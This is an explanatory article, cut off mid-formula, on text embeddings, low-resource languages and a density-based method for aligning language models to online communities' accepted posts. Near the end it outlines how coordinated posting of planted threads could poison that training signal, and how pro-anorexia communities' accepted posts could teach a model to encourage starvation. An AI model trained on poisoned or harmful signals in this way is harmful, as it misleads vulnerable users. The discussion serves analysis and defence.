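# Multilingual embedding distortions and the alignment of language models to low-resource language communities

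## Text embeddings, low-resource languages and alignment to a community

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A model called an encoder computes it, and a good encoder gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Search engines use embeddings to match a question with the pages that answer it. More recently, researchers have also used them to align language models, which means fitting a model's behaviour to what people want or accept. If nobody has asked the members of a community what they want, a developer can embed the posts that the community has let stand. The developer can then treat a new reply whose embedding is close to many of theirs as one the members would probably accept.

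That inference depends on accurate distances between embeddings, and most encoders are trained mainly on English and a handful of other large languages. When people write in a small language, mix languages or use dialect, the embeddings of two texts may be close together or far apart for reasons that have little to do with what the texts say, let alone with what anyone accepts.

### From a sentence to a vector

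Before an encoder processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into subwords from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pieces in a large body of text. A common English word becomes a single subword, but a word from a language that was rare in that text is split into many. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) describes an encoder that Meta trained on about 4,200 language varieties. The tokenizer Meta started with, from the English-centred language model Llama 3, needed an average of 79 subwords per sentence across 200 languages. Meta then doubled the vocabulary, drawing the new entries from a balanced sample of languages, which reduced the average to 44. For a few Asian languages with their own scripts, the count fell by a factor of more than six.

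Each piece then gets a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, each piece's vector takes in information from the others, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Pooling then reduces the vectors of all the pieces to a single vector for the sentence. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) concentrates on two pooling methods, averaging the vectors of all the pieces and keeping only the vector of the last piece. Janeiro and colleagues instead put a special marker in front of the sentence and keep the marker's final vector.

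The usual measure of how near two embeddings lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Many systems first scale every embedding to length one, as Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *LAReQA*, did for a test of question answering across languages. The denominator then drops out. For such unit vectors the squared distance d² holds the same information, because ‖u − v‖² multiplies out to ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u · v), and so

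d² = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

The unit vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and a squared distance d² of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, which equals 2 − 1.6. A third unit vector, w = (0.6, 0.8), has a cosine of 0.6 with u and a squared distance of 0.80 from it, so v is closer to u by both measures. The measures can disagree when the vectors are not scaled to unit length. Doubling the length of v leaves its cosine with u at 0.8 but raises its squared distance from u to 1.80, which is more than w's 0.80.

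A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, though. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, a survey, warn that the average cosine across a whole space can be quite high, and advise reading any single value against that average. (High averages are a symptom of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into few directions.)

Pooling alone makes poor embeddings. A network that has only learned to fill in missing words gives vectors whose distances track meaning badly, and developers repair this with contrastive training, which *Text2Token* (2025) still describes as the dominant method. Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026), in *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages*, set out the version that uses triplets. Each triplet has an anchor sentence a, a positive p that should lie near it, and a hard negative n that resembles the anchor but means something else.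 The loss for one anchor is

−log [ e^(s(a, p)/τ) / Σⱼ ( e^(s(a, pⱼ)/τ) + e^(s(a, nⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all positives and negatives in the current batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply small differences count. Training lowers the loss, and the only way to lower it is to raise the anchor's similarity to its own positive relative to everything else in the batch. Suppose the positive stands at 0.8, a single rival at 0.6, and τ is 0.1. The fraction in the brackets is then about 0.88. Push the rival out to 0.4 and it rises to 0.98.

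The training pairs therefore determine what closeness means in the finished embedding space. Basoz and colleagues use positives that follow logically from the anchor. Janeiro and colleagues use translations as positives, and a hard negative for "It was carrying a special mission unit" is the same sentence with "not" added. None of these pairs shows whether anyone approved of a sentence.

Basoz and colleagues note that triplets for contrastive training are plentiful in English but missing for hundreds of other languages, some with many millions of speakers. The common substitute is to train a multilingual network on English triplets and rely on the benefit carrying over to other languages, but the size of that benefit varies widely. They compared cosine similarities from XLM-R, a widely used multilingual network, with human ratings of sentence pairs, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement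 in ranking. English-only contrastive training raised the score for Marathi from 55.7 to 81.6 and for Hausa from 4.1 to 48.2, but for Indonesian only from 46.7 to 47.1.

### Preference pairs, and who has none

Alignment usually starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt x with two replies, one of which, y⁺, a person has marked as better than the other, y⁻. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict such judgements and then applied reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model π so as to lower

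−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β governs how far the model may drift from the copy. Each update makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently has the two in the wrong order. Nothing in the formula depends on who ordered the pair, or on how. Any procedure that can rank two replies can supply data for DPO, including a procedure that ranks them badly.

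The response pairs that people have ranked are overwhelmingly in English. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used open collections in *When Data is the Algorithm* and found that four were 96 to 99% English. The fifth, TuluDPO, is about 12% non-English, mainly French and German. Collections with native speakers' judgements are small. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combines two of them for a total of 4,885 training examples in 14 languages, or roughly 350 per language.

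A small community could borrow the English preference pairs, since developers already translate such data and apply English-trained scoring models to other languages. *CroCo* (2026), which calls preference alignment outside English "comparatively underexplored", cites some earlier work that found these models robust across languages and some that found substantial gaps. Even when the transfer succeeds, the result reflects the judgement of whoever rated the English replies. That judgement is probably adequate for whether a sum is right, but much less clearly so for how bluntly a younger person may correct an older one.

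A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, though researchers use the term loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) finds that definitions draw on four things: a language's social and political position, its human and digital resources, the artifacts that exist for it (linguistic descriptions, data, technical infrastructure), and how much influence its speakers have over what gets built. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found the label applied to 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of research papers, with between a few hundred and over a billion speakers each. They also scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 based on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that exist for each. Of these languages, 73.6% scored below 10 and 2.4% above 50.

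The number of speakers does not reliably predict these scores. Basque and Welsh score well for their size because institutions and volunteers have worked on them. Malay has roughly 250 million speakers on a broad count but scores 24, largely because developers file the data under the code for Indonesian. The gap between training and testing is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on an encoder. The broadest web corpus in the index includes 1,871 languages but the benchmarks include 210, so developers can train on many languages in which nobody can readily check the result.

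A community that writes in a low-resource language will seldom have its own preference pairs. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, give reasons that aren't specific to language. Annotation costs money and needs an institution to organise it, outside raters may misread the community, and in some groups, such as support forums for people with eating disorders, asking members for their preferences can do harm. Yet these communities post every day. Members answer some posts and ignore others, and moderators remove a few. Gerard and Volkova treat the posts that survive as evidence of what the community accepts. They rank candidate replies by acceptance density, which measures how closely accepted replies from similar contexts surround each candidate in embedding space. The ranking yields preference pairs for DPO without requiring members to annotate anything.

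The method is attractive, but Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance records only what active members and moderators let pass. It leaves out people who only read, people who have left and people whom others have pushed to the margins, though a model trained on it will answer them too. They also restrict the method to stable communities with enough posts to estimate a density, and hold that small communities still need explicit human judgements. This is a problem for small languages, since a community without labels will often be short of posts as well.

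### What a multilingual space should do

If the posts exist, the encoder that turns them into vectors should meet two conditions, which *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) states formally. The first is that the ranking of all similarities within each language should match the ranking in a trustworthy reference space. If "dog" lies nearer to "cat" than to "bark" in the reference space, then *Hund* should lie nearer to *Katze* than to *bellen* in the German part of the multilingual space. In practice the reference is often English, so other languages tend to be judged by how well they match the English ranking.

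The other condition is cross-lingual alignment, which requires translations of the same text to lie close together. This kind of alignment is a property of a vector space and has nothing to do with what people want from a model. *Lost in Alignment* (Pallucchini, Malandri and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is useful in practice because, if texts in a low-resource language lie close to their translations in a high-resource language, a classifier built for the high-resource language also works for the low-resource one.

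Roy and colleagues distinguished two degrees of cross-lingual alignment. Weak alignment holds when a text's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. Strong alignment, which implies weak alignment, holds when the translation is nearer than any text with a different meaning in any language, including the text's own. Suppose "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with *Hund*, 0.55 with *Katze* and 0.80 with "cat". Weak alignment holds because *Hund* is the nearest German word, but strong alignment fails because "cat" is nearer still. A search limited to German would not reveal the problem, but a search across both languages would return "cat" first.

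Researchers differ on whether an embedding space can have all of these properties at once. Bafna and colleagues prove that it can, and that the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so about 30 extra dimensions would be enough for 7,000 languages. They conclude that the failures seen in practice come from data and training. Hämmerl and colleagues doubt that strong cross-lingual alignment is attainable without losing valuable language-specific information, partly because cultures divide up meanings differently and some concepts translate imperfectly. The two positions are compatible because the proof assumes a single set of concepts that every language expresses. That assumption is harmless for a concept like "dog", but it leaves out much of the difficulty of representing what counts as a respectful answer in a particular community.

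### Three situations

How much each condition matters depends on which languages the community writes in. If it uses one small language throughout, the accepted posts and the candidate replies are all in that language, so the embedding mainly needs to place similar texts near each other within it. Cross-lingual alignment helps only indirectly, by allowing training in English to improve the embeddings of the small language.

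In a community that mixes languages, members code-switch, meaning they use two or more languages in one conversation or sentence, so two replies with the same content may differ in language. Such a community needs the strong form because its pool of accepted posts is mixed. Even the strong form is an imperfect guide, since its definition assigns each text exactly one language and a code-mixed sentence contains more than one.

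Some communities include a dialect minority, such as speakers of a regional variety on a forum where most people write the standard language. Most accepted posts come from the majority, and the encoder may place a reply in dialect far from them because of its spelling and vocabulary, whatever its content. The minority would be outnumbered even with a perfect encoder, and an imperfect one also puts their replies farther from the accepted posts. Accuracy for the whole forum could still be high, because dialect writers make up so little of it.

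Counting texts by language does not show which of these groups people belong to. In the two preference collections with native speakers' judgements, 13.1% of the examples about regional knowledge were in a language other than the region's own.

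## Turning a community's accepted posts into a training signal

Gerard and Volkova published density-guided response optimization (DGRO) in March 2026. It is a form of representation-based alignment, which takes its training signal from distances between embeddings instead of people's explicit comparisons. DGRO works only if the replies a community accepts cluster in embedding space, away from the ones it rejects.

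Researchers of online communities also infer norms from what members accept, but without an encoder. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three coders examined 50 posts from five health forums on Reddit, choosing posts whose comments varied most in score. They inferred the members' unwritten norms from the comments that scored well or badly. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 100 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), finds a persistent gap between a forum's stated rules and the posts its members reward. Votes therefore contain information that the rules lack, and DGRO tries to extract it without anyone having to read the posts.

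### From accepted replies to preference pairs

The method stores each accepted reply rᵢ with its context hᵢ, the post or conversation that it answered. A fixed encoder φ turns contexts and replies into vectors. For a new context h, the method finds the k = 150 stored contexts nearest to it, and the replies to those contexts become the comparison set. A candidate reply r then gets the acceptance density

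D(r | h) = (1/k) Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(r) − φ(rᵢ)‖² / 2σ² )

where the sum runs over the 150 neighbours. Each term is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 when the candidate coincides with an accepted reply and shrinks towards 0 as the two move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Gerard and Volkova choose σ by the median heuristic, a standard rule that uses the median distance between points in the sample. An accepted reply at exactly that distance contributes exp(−½), or about 0.61. If an encoder stretched every distance by the same factor, σ would stretch with them and the scores would stay the same.

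The default encoder, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, comes with code that scales its vectors to length one, so the squared distance is 2 − 2cos and each term becomes exp(−(1 − cos)/σ²). With σ = 1 and, to keep the sum short, only three neighbours, a candidate with cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to the three accepted replies scores 0.67. A candidate with cosines of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 0.60, even though it nearly copies one of them. With a bandwidth this wide, a reply that is moderately close to many accepted posts therefore scores higher than one that is very close to a few. That is a sensible way to find common ground, but it lowers the score of any reply that resembles only a minority's posts.

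Choosing neighbours by context matters because a reply such as "Talk to a lawyer" can suit a question about dismissal but not one about holiday cover. The method therefore uses the encoder both to choose neighbours and to compute the score. In a mixed-language community, an encoder that separates texts by language can distort both steps.

For each prompt, a higher-scoring candidate becomes y⁺, a lower-scoring one becomes y⁻, and DPO trains the language model on the resulting preference pairs. The pairs keep only the order of the scores, so scores of 0.67 and 0.66 produce the same kind of pair as scores of 0.67 and 0.40.

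Preference pairs can also be obtained from ordinary posts without using density. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* turns each post into a question, has the model answer it several times, and scores the answers using the original post as a reference. It reports a 9.37% improvement over traditional methods on Alpaca Eval 2, a test of general instruction-following. DGRO depends much more heavily on the embedding geometry because it compares each answer with a whole neighbourhood of replies rather than a single post.

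### The test on Reddit

Gerard and Volkova first tried the idea where they could look up the answer. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. Each pair answers the same post, and the preferred comment has the higher score even though its writer posted no earlier than the other's, so it cannot owe its lead to longer exposure. Gerard and Volkova embedded all the training replies, preferred or not, and ignored the labels. They then checked how often the denser reply in a test pair was the one that members had preferred. The results, in per cent of pairs, cover seven subreddits:

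| Subreddit | Test pairs | Nearest neighbours | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| askhr | 395 | 55 | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| askbaking | 1,544 | 49 | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| askculinary | 2,563 | 50 | 51 | 57 | 72 |
| askhistorians | 164 | 58 | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| changemyview | 1,836 | 49 | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| asksocialscience | 188 | 50 | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 52 | 49 | 65 | 72 |

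Local density is the DGRO score. Global density replaces the 150 neighbours with a fixed random set of 1,000 training replies. The supervised model is a three-billion-parameter reward model that the dataset's makers trained on human comparisons. Random guessing would score 50.

Averaged over the seven subreddits, local density scores 64%, global density 57% and the supervised model 72%. Local density thus recovers a little under two thirds of the supervised model's advantage over guessing, which is impressive for a method that uses no labels. The share varies widely between subreddits, though. It is nearly all of the advantage on askhistorians and about a third on askculinary. The margins of error that Gerard and Volkova give for local density, 1 to 4 points, also look too small, because the usual 95% margin with 164 or 188 test pairs is about 7 points.

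The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the 150 most similar contexts and predicts the most common preference label among them. In the Stanford data, this label records only whether the preferred comment is in slot A or slot B, and the slots were assigned at random. If the baseline uses those labels, it should score about 50% however good the neighbours are, so its low score would not be evidence that modelling the density of replies matters.

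Global density is the better comparison, and in most communities it supports Gerard and Volkova's view that context matters. The exception is askhr, where 1,000 random replies do almost as well as the 150 relevant ones. Perhaps members of that forum reward a general manner of answering that suits most questions. The data efficiency figures fit this explanation. On askhr, the method reached 95% of its best accuracy with only 50 training pairs, fewer than the 150 neighbours it looks for, so it could not select a local subset. Askhistorians needed 1,450 pairs to reach the same threshold. Needing few pairs is less encouraging for a small community when the best accuracy is close to guessing. On askculinary, 95% of the best accuracy is only 54%.

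Accuracy also rises with the strength of agreement, which Gerard and Volkova measure by how many times more votes the preferred comment received. The rank correlation is 0.48 across all communities. It is statistically significant in four of the seven individual communities and reaches 0.90 on asksciencefiction. They argue that density must reflect the community's judgement, because a fixed bias towards certain replies would not produce this pattern.

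A curve that rises with the score gap shows only that density correlates with something members like. When two comments have nearly equal scores, the label is nearly random, and no method can predict it well. When one has ten times the votes of the other, any feature that members value even slightly will predict the label better, including relevance to the question. The correlation could reflect shared norms or merely shared subject matter, since *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that similarity in embedding space is different from agreement.

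The test also does not match the name "acceptance density". Every comment in the Stanford data has a score of at least 2, so it received more upvotes than downvotes from other users. Both replies in every pair were accepted in this sense, and the test measures which one members liked better. Pairs of upvoted comments therefore cannot establish Gerard and Volkova's further claim that rejected content lies in sparser regions. The votes are also not independent judgements. Reddit scores are public, and the dataset's makers warn that a high score attracts further votes.

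Gerard and Volkova next trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on density-ranked pairs. They checked how often it gave the members' preferred comment a higher average probability per subword than the other comment. They report that it recovered a substantial fraction of the accuracy of the same model trained on real labels, and that four other base models from the Gemma and Llama families scored within 0.6 points of it. Training on these pairs needs to be tested separately because a better predictor of votes does not always make a better training signal. Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Reddit votes, used them to fine-tune language models, and found that the best vote predictor did not produce the best-aligned model.

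### Eating-disorder support and VK

The communities that motivated the method have no labelled pairs. Gerard and Volkova used eating-disorder support communities on Reddit (about 9.2 million posts), specialised forums (1.6 million) and Twitter (43,000). They also used VKontakte (VK, a Russian-language social network) communities that document and discuss an ongoing conflict (8.3 million posts). They measured acceptance by upvotes and depth of discussion on Reddit, replies and continued threads on the forums, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on VK.

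Three commercial language models (GPT-5-nano, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash) acted as judges. They compared replies for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how well a reply matched the community's usual tone and way of talking. Each judged every comparison three times, with the order of the replies shuffled. DGRO's opponents were an off-the-shelf model, a model with examples of community posts in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned on the community's text. DGRO won the following percentages of comparisons:

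| Community | Off-the-shelf model | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| VK | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

Fine-tuning is the opponent that matters, because it uses the same posts without any geometry, and against it the advantage is small. For the Reddit communities, Gerard and Volkova's running text has 58.8% with a p-value below 0.001, but their results table has 53.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. The tabulated figure is the one to use, since it comes with a margin of error, and it implies a p-value of about 0.02. (There are other slips of this kind. Their description of the Reddit test lists five subreddits, two of which are missing from the seven with results.)

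Some of the DGRO model's advantage over the fine-tuned model may have little to do with norms. Gerard and Volkova observe that the fine-tuned model often repeats itself. In their sample exchange, a member is close to bingeing, and the fine-tuned model apologises repeatedly while the DGRO model suggests pausing and taking a breath. Almost any preference training that discourages repetition would produce a better reply than the fine-tuned model's.

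To check the language models used as judges, Gerard and Volkova asked three experts per community to assess 50 examples from each setting. The experts' agreement was moderate, at 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' combined verdict matched the expert majority in 78% of cases. This is decent support for the judges, but the experts compared a generated reply with a real one, whereas the win rates come from comparing two generated replies, which may be harder to tell apart.

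### English encoders and a Russian test

Nothing in the formula refers to a language, but the Reddit result may not carry over to every community with enough posts, because the three encoders Gerard and Volkova tried are all English. Replacing all-mpnet-base-v2 with E5-large-v2 raised accuracy by about a point in every subreddit, and replacing it with MiniLM lowered accuracy by one or two points. Sentence Transformers lists all-mpnet-base-v2 and *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* under English, and Hugging Face labels *e5-large-v2* the same way. According to the Hugging Face card for the earlier *e5-large*, that model works only for English texts.

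All three encoders also had an unusual advantage on Reddit. Sentence Transformers trained all-mpnet-base-v2 and MiniLM on the same 1.17 billion pairs, of which 726 million (62%) came from Reddit comments. For E5, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, paired Reddit posts with their comments and removed comments that scored below 1. Contrastive training on such pairs moves a post's embedding closer to those of replies that Reddit users did not vote down. These encoders may therefore hold some information about approval on Reddit before anyone estimates a density, but there is no reason to expect the same for a forum in Hausa or Quechua.

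The VK trial is the only one outside English, and Gerard and Volkova name no separate encoder for it. If they used one of the three above, the distances between Russian replies came from a model trained to compare English texts. If they used a multilingual encoder, readers need to know which one. In either case, the 55.3% win rate over fine-tuning compares two finished models, so it does not show that members preferred denser Russian replies, the link that the Reddit test examined.

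Researchers could check this directly using likes on VK replies. They could collect pairs in which the later reply received more likes and count how often it also had the higher density. A good result would not show whether the same holds for small languages, because Russian is a large language with plenty of digital text.

The fixed k = 150 is also a problem for small communities. If a forum has only 300 stored threads, the "nearest" 150 contexts are half of them, and local density becomes close to global density. On Reddit, global density averaged 57%, versus 64% for local density. A smaller k would keep the neighbours relevant but leave fewer replies to average over, and Gerard and Volkova find that the estimate becomes unstable when neighbourhoods are too narrow.

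### When every candidate is far from the accepted posts

Gerard and Volkova describe a failure from one of the eating-disorder communities. A member argues that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, is not necessarily unsafe when it comes from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes its own version. In the real reply, someone with medical training objects that nobody can guarantee the safety of such copies. Two candidate replies were generated for training. In one, the writer claims to be a pharmacist and asks whether there is a shortage. The other explains what a keto diet is. Neither reply is useful, and acceptance density ranked the keto explanation higher.

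The method picks a winner even when every candidate is bad. With σ = 1, suppose one bad candidate has a cosine of 0.10 with each of its neighbours and another has 0.05. They score 0.41 and 0.39, whereas a good reply with a cosine of 0.6 would score 0.67. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first candidate, although the difference between the two scores may come from one shared word.

For a small language, the same failure can happen even when the candidates are good. If the encoder places texts in that language badly, an appropriate reply may be as far from the accepted posts as a useless one, and their ranking becomes close to random. A developer could discard prompts where no candidate reaches a minimum score. That would have removed the keto pair, but where the encoder is the problem, it would also discard good replies, perhaps most of those in the language or dialect the encoder handles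 worst.

### Whose acceptance counts

Even with a perfect encoder, the accepted posts are an imperfect record of what members want, because moderators miss most of what they would be expected to remove. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, studied the 97 most popular communities on Reddit and found that moderators removed one in twenty comments that broke widely accepted norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020–21. A single comment's survival is therefore poor evidence that anyone approved of it. The pool as a whole is more reliable, because such violations made up only about 6% of comments in the earlier period and 4% in the later one. An average over 150 replies is still usable with a few bad ones if they are scattered, but not if they cluster around particular topics.

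The problem with training on accepted posts is worse when a community's members sincerely approve of something harmful. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders and mapped who retweeted whom. Several groups whose members mostly retweeted one another promoted anorexia, including one with many posts in Spanish and another with posts in Portuguese. The replies in these groups expressed more joy and love than the original posts did.

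Gerard and Volkova count replies and retweets as signs of acceptance on Twitter. A model trained on posts accepted by a group that glorifies anorexia could learn to encourage starvation in a warm and convincing voice, and judges who looked only for relevance and authenticity might rate it highly. The signal is different on Reddit because the company banned forums that glorified anorexia in 2018. What a community appears to accept therefore depends partly on what its platform allows, and not only on what its members want.

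Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that DGRO reproduces whatever norms it finds, and that any correction has to come from filtering the data or adding safety constraints afterwards. They also worry that the signal leaves out some people, such as silent readers, and that using the method across a whole platform could entrench the norms of whoever dominates it. Without the community's consent, some form of governance and a way for people to seek redress, they would use DGRO only for analysis and not deploy it.

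They also warn that coordinated voting or posting could poison the signal. A small community would be the easiest target. If a topic has few genuine threads, 75 planted threads with approved replies could supply half of the 150 neighbours for every new question about it.

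## Why similar wording is not agreement

Density-guided response optimization treats closeness in embedding space as a sign of acceptance, but two texts can be close because they discuss the same topic in the same words, even when their writers disagree. Encoders have this problem even in English, so a developer who gets poor results in a small language cannot attribute all of them to the language.

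Blair and colleagues distinguish semantic similarity, which is closeness in topic and wording, from preferential similarity, which holds when the same person would endorse both texts. In their example, the anchor is a statement that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics if people want to be free. One alternative repeats the anchor but changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other is a differently worded claim that freedom requires secular legislation. Anyone who agrees with the anchor would choose the secular statement, but Sentence-T5-XL, the best of the 25 existing encoders they compared, places the reversed statement closer to the anchor, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 compared with 0.82 for the secular one.

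### Splitting the cosine

To explain the error, Blair and colleagues assume that, on any one topic, a few directions in the embedding space carry stance and values. Each embedding then has a part S in those directions and a remainder T, which holds wording and style. Because S and T are perpendicular, the cosine of two unit vectors is the sum of a stance term and a wording term. Take an anchor a, a statement p that its writer prefers and a statement n that the writer likes less. The difference between the two cosines, called the margin, is

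cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = a_S · (p_S − n_S) + a_T · (p_T − n_T) = Δ_S + Δ_T

The encoder ranks the pair correctly when the margin is positive. In the legal/illegal example, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. Suppose stance contributed +0.10. Wording then contributed −0.15. Cosine gives the two terms equal weight, so a large difference in wording can outweigh a difference in stance.

In ordinary discussion, Δ_S and Δ_T are usually correlated. People who write "unborn child" tend to disagree about abortion with people who write "reproductive rights", so an encoder that matched only vocabulary would still predict many of their votes. Blair and colleagues grouped statements into fifths by their cosine similarity to what each voter had written. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the closest fifth than in the most distant. Cosine similarity therefore predicts approval, but this result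 cannot show whether Δ_S or Δ_T is responsible.

### Natural and hard triplets

Blair and colleagues used 11 datasets from online deliberation to separate the terms, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements. Three are surveys in which people wrote an opinion and then rated AI-written statements. The others come from Remesh and Polis, platforms where people write statements and vote on one another's. A natural triplet consists of a participant's own text, a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower.

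GPT-4o also rewrote participants' texts into 875 hard triplets. In each, the preferred statement keeps the stance but changes the wording, while the distractor keeps the wording but reverses the stance. Guessing would score 50% on either kind of triplet.

| Encoder | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 |
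| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |

The three encoders that Gerard and Volkova tried rank in the same order here as on Reddit: e5-large-v2 is best, followed by their default, all-mpnet-base-v2, and then all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which scores 55.7% on the natural triplets. The Reddit comments were also natural, so shared wording may account for much of their method's 64%.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in natural data comes almost entirely from wording, but the test doesn't support so strong a claim. In a sample of triplets from the same rewriting prompt, the distractor shared 70% of its vocabulary with the anchor, while the agreeing statement shared 12%. Forum replies seldom show such a clear gap. Wording would outweigh a modest stance term in such triplets, but that term could still help with ordinary replies. The 8.2% is therefore not an error rate to expect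 in use, but it does show that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict.

The natural averages are also less reliable than they look, because each of the 11 datasets counts equally and four of them are Polis conversations with 58 participants in total.

Blair and colleagues do not name the language of the datasets, but it appears to be English, with at most a few exceptions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), the source of the abortion surveys, recruited US residents, and *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) describes the Remesh participants as a representative sample of Americans. The largest Polis conversation took place in Kentucky, according to The Computational Democracy Project. The others concern Seattle, Brexit, Canada and New Zealand. (The Canadian one could contain some French.)

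Newer and larger encoders have the same weakness. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed three encoders to find arguments for or against a claim in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. With the strongest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results on one test set were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting the word in the query that specified the side changed the query's cosine similarity with such arguments by only 0.036 on average.

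Long sentences can make the problem worse, because changing one word in fifty may be enough to reverse the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about scholarship funding, embedded with the multilingual encoder SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produced a version with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, and negating one of the two raised the similarity to 0.98.

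*ArguAgent* (2026), a tool that groups school pupils for science discussions, switched from embeddings to a language model for sorting answers because "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" had similar embeddings. Explicit negation is the easiest to detect of the four changes of meaning in *ALEE* (2026), a multilingual test of encoders, so disagreement that depends on a role or a single content word is probably harder.

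### Tuning on conflicts, or learning from votes

Blair and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, decorrelated preference tuning, trains the encoder on synthetic hard triplets. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five opinions on each of 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote a sample of them as it had for the test. For each triplet, training lowers

log(1 + e^(−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n))))

The loss falls as the agreeing statement moves closer to the anchor relative to the distractor. To show why this helps, Blair and colleagues write the margin as Δ_S + λΔ_T, where Δ_S is the stance term, Δ_T is the wording term and λ is the weight on wording. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1. They prove that if wording favours the distractor on average for any given stance parts, every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower expected loss than λ = 1. Training to convergence would push λ below zero and penalise shared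 wording, so they stop early. For Sentence-T5-XL, 750 triplets and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor were enough.

Tuning raises Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 48.3% to 80.0% on hard triplets, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on natural ones. Among 442 test participants, tuning improved the predictions for 52% and worsened them for 31%. The gains also depend on the encoder. After tuning, e5-large-v2 scores 78.7% on hard triplets, but BGE-large scores only 32.8% and all-mpnet-base-v2, Gerard and Volkova's default encoder, scores 27.4%. Their default would therefore still choose the reversed statement almost three times in four, and its accuracy on natural triplets rises by less than a percentage point.

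The training method needs a language model that can reliably reverse an opinion. When Blair and colleagues deliberately swapped the two statements in 30% of the training triplets, accuracy on hard triplets fell from 80.0% to 64.1%, and at 50% the benefit disappeared. A developer working in a small language would need to know how often the model makes that mistake in that language.

Tuning an encoder for stance can also make it worse at matching topics. Sparacino and colleagues trained their encoders with negatives that all shared the claim but took the wrong side. After this training, the share of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results that had the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on one test set. Adding off-topic negatives reduced these errors, but Instructor-XL, a smaller encoder, then returned wrong-side arguments 31.4% of the time, up from 17.5%. This trade-off matters for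 acceptance density because the same encoder both finds the relevant contexts and scores the replies. A developer could limit the damage by using the original encoder to find contexts and the tuned one to score replies.

The other remedy leaves the encoder alone and learns from votes which directions matter. For each topic, Blair and colleagues fit a matrix L that reduces an embedding to 20 numbers, and score a statement x for the writer of a by

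U = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

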